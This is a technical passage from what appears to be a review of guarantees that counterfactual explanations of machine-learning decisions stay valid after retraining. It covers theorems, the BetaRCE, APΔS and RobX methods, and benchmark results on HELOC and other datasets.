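Their theorem states that for any positive ε and ℓ, with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−kε²/2) − exp(−ℓ²/2),

F(x) > R − ε − (δ + ℓs)·κ.

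The first exponential comes from applying McDiarmid's inequality to the neighbors. The second is a sub-Gaussian tail bound for the randomness in retraining, a term that the theorems of Hamman and colleagues lack. The neighbors no longer need to be normally distributed.

The difficulty is κ, which measures how much denser the neighbors are around x than the data is. D is an average over all the data, and κ converts it into a limit near x. If the data filled a 40-dimensional unit cube evenly and the neighbors had σ = 0.1, κ would be about a billion. If the data lay on a thin surface, normally distributed neighbors would fall off it and κ would be infinite. Drawing neighbors from the 1% of the data closest to x lowers κ to 10, but those neighbors may be far away, which raises the distance penalty in R. Xu and Wu leave κ, among other problems, for future work and report no experiments.

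One proof covers retraining in which a few training examples change and the loss is convex. Both models start from the same weights and train for one pass over the data, with the changed examples last. The proof bounds |f(x) − F(x)| at every input in terms of the step sizes on those examples. If the margin f(x) − 0.5 exceeds this bound, approval is certain and the neighbors are unnecessary.

No score computed from the original model can protect against every deliberate change. Hamman and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that a lender could adopt a model identical to f except at or around x, where it reverses the decision. Reversing it only at x breaks the Lipschitz condition. But their theorem holds for each F separately, so it also covers a targeted change that meets both the Lipschitz condition and the condition with ε'. The limit on how F may differ from f protects the applicant,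 whether or not the lender intended the difference.

### Sampling retrained models

Training a sample of models and checking the prediction of each one avoids these assumptions. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) does this with a method called BetaRCE. The user specifies what may change, such as the seed, the architecture or the training sample. BetaRCE then trains 32 models that vary in those ways and adjusts a counterfactual until enough of them assign it the desired class. The stricter of its two main settings requires 95% confidence that at least 90% of all such models would do so, which means all 32 must assign the desired class.

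If the counterfactual had been chosen without using the vote, approval by all 32 models would suggest that about 98.5% of new models approve it. On HELOC and a diabetes dataset, the measured rates were between 88.0% and 97.5%. Stępka and colleagues attribute the one result below 90% to the 5% chance of error that the method allows. The search probably explains more of the gap, because it tries many points against the same 32 models and keeps the closest one they all approve.

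Marzari and colleagues sample weight changes instead of retrained models. They prove that determining whether any weight change up to a given size reverses a decision is NP-complete. Their method, APΔS, draws 1,378 random changes within the limit. If all of them leave the approval intact, then with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of such changes do. APΔS also searches for counterfactuals, and Kostrzewa and Zięba checked its results with a fresh sample after the search. On a wine-quality dataset, APΔS returned a counterfactual for 99.8% of requests, but the fresh check certified only 78.0%.

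Other work also treats retraining as the source of randomness. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes guarantees of this kind for random forests, which combine many decision trees. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires the mean approval probability across an ensemble to exceed a chosen minimum. Here too, many individual models can reject even when the mean is high.

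### Does real retraining meet the conditions?

The condition that F(x) has mean f(x) is the hardest to defend. If the original model came from the same random training procedure as the new ones, the mean of F(x) is the procedure's mean output, and f(x) differs from it by chance. A search for the closest counterfactual favors points where f(x) happens to be above that mean. At those points, retraining lowers the approval probability on average, which is a mean shift.

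The results of Hamman and colleagues suggest such a shift. The closest counterfactuals lie almost exactly on the boundary, where symmetric noise would leave about half of them valid, but on four of the five datasets only 13.5% to 26.6% survived. The pattern depends on the measure of closeness, though, since 38% to 81% survived when the search instead minimized the sum of absolute feature changes.

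Marzari and colleagues show that random weight changes can also violate the condition. In their example, a network with two ReLUs outputs 0.52, and independent uniform changes of up to 0.3 in every weight shift the mean output by only about 0.0001. The example shows that the two definitions differ, but not that the difference matters in practice.

Changes in the training data can shift the mean much more. If a tenth of the labels flip at random, a well-fitted model's output of 0.9 falls to 0.82, because its probabilities move toward one half. This fits the measurements by Kostrzewa and Zięba, who found that randomly flipping 1% to 10% of the training labels moved probabilities by 0.045 on average, the most of the eight kinds of change they tested. Retraining on a resampled dataset moved probabilities less (0.039) but reversed more predictions (4.9%, compared with 3.7% for label flips).

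Their benchmark is the broadest recent test of whether guarantees hold after real retraining. For each of four datasets, they trained five networks and 1,000 changed versions, 25 of each kind per network. The table shows the average share of valid counterfactuals that stayed valid, and the distance on HELOC, measured relative to each feature's typical spread. RobX, a predecessor of T-Rex designed for decision trees, computes its score by taking the mean output over random neighbors and subtracting the standard deviation of those outputs.

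| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine | HELOC | Distance, HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard counterfactual | 67.8% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 83.5% | 95.7% | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| Nearest approved example | 94.8% | 85.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.959 |

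A guarantee for small weight changes gave little protection against retraining. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small random weight changes, but only 11% survived retraining from new starting weights. APΔS was built for the mildest kind of weight change, which reversed 0.95% of ordinary predictions. When Kostrzewa and Zięba used independently trained networks to set its limit on weight changes, it found no counterfactual for any of the applicants they tried.

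RobX's result supports the idea that a model's behavior around an input predicts what retraining will do there. It does not confirm the conditions of the 2023 theorem, since the benchmark did not measure ε' or the mean of F(x) at each counterfactual, and did not include T-Rex. On HELOC, RobX's counterfactuals also required more than twice as much change from applicants as standard ones. Distance alone did not prevent failures, since the nearest approved examples were almost as far away and failed 17% of the time.

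How far a language model's outputs move depends on the model and on what one measures. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different seeds drift apart and then slowly reconverge, while smaller ones never reconverge. Predictions agreed better for frequent words than for rare ones, so no single small ν fits all inputs.

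Fine-tuning also adds random variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the seed changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek with three seeds. The model's benchmark scores varied more between seeds than with any change of data or method, but all three versions reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length.
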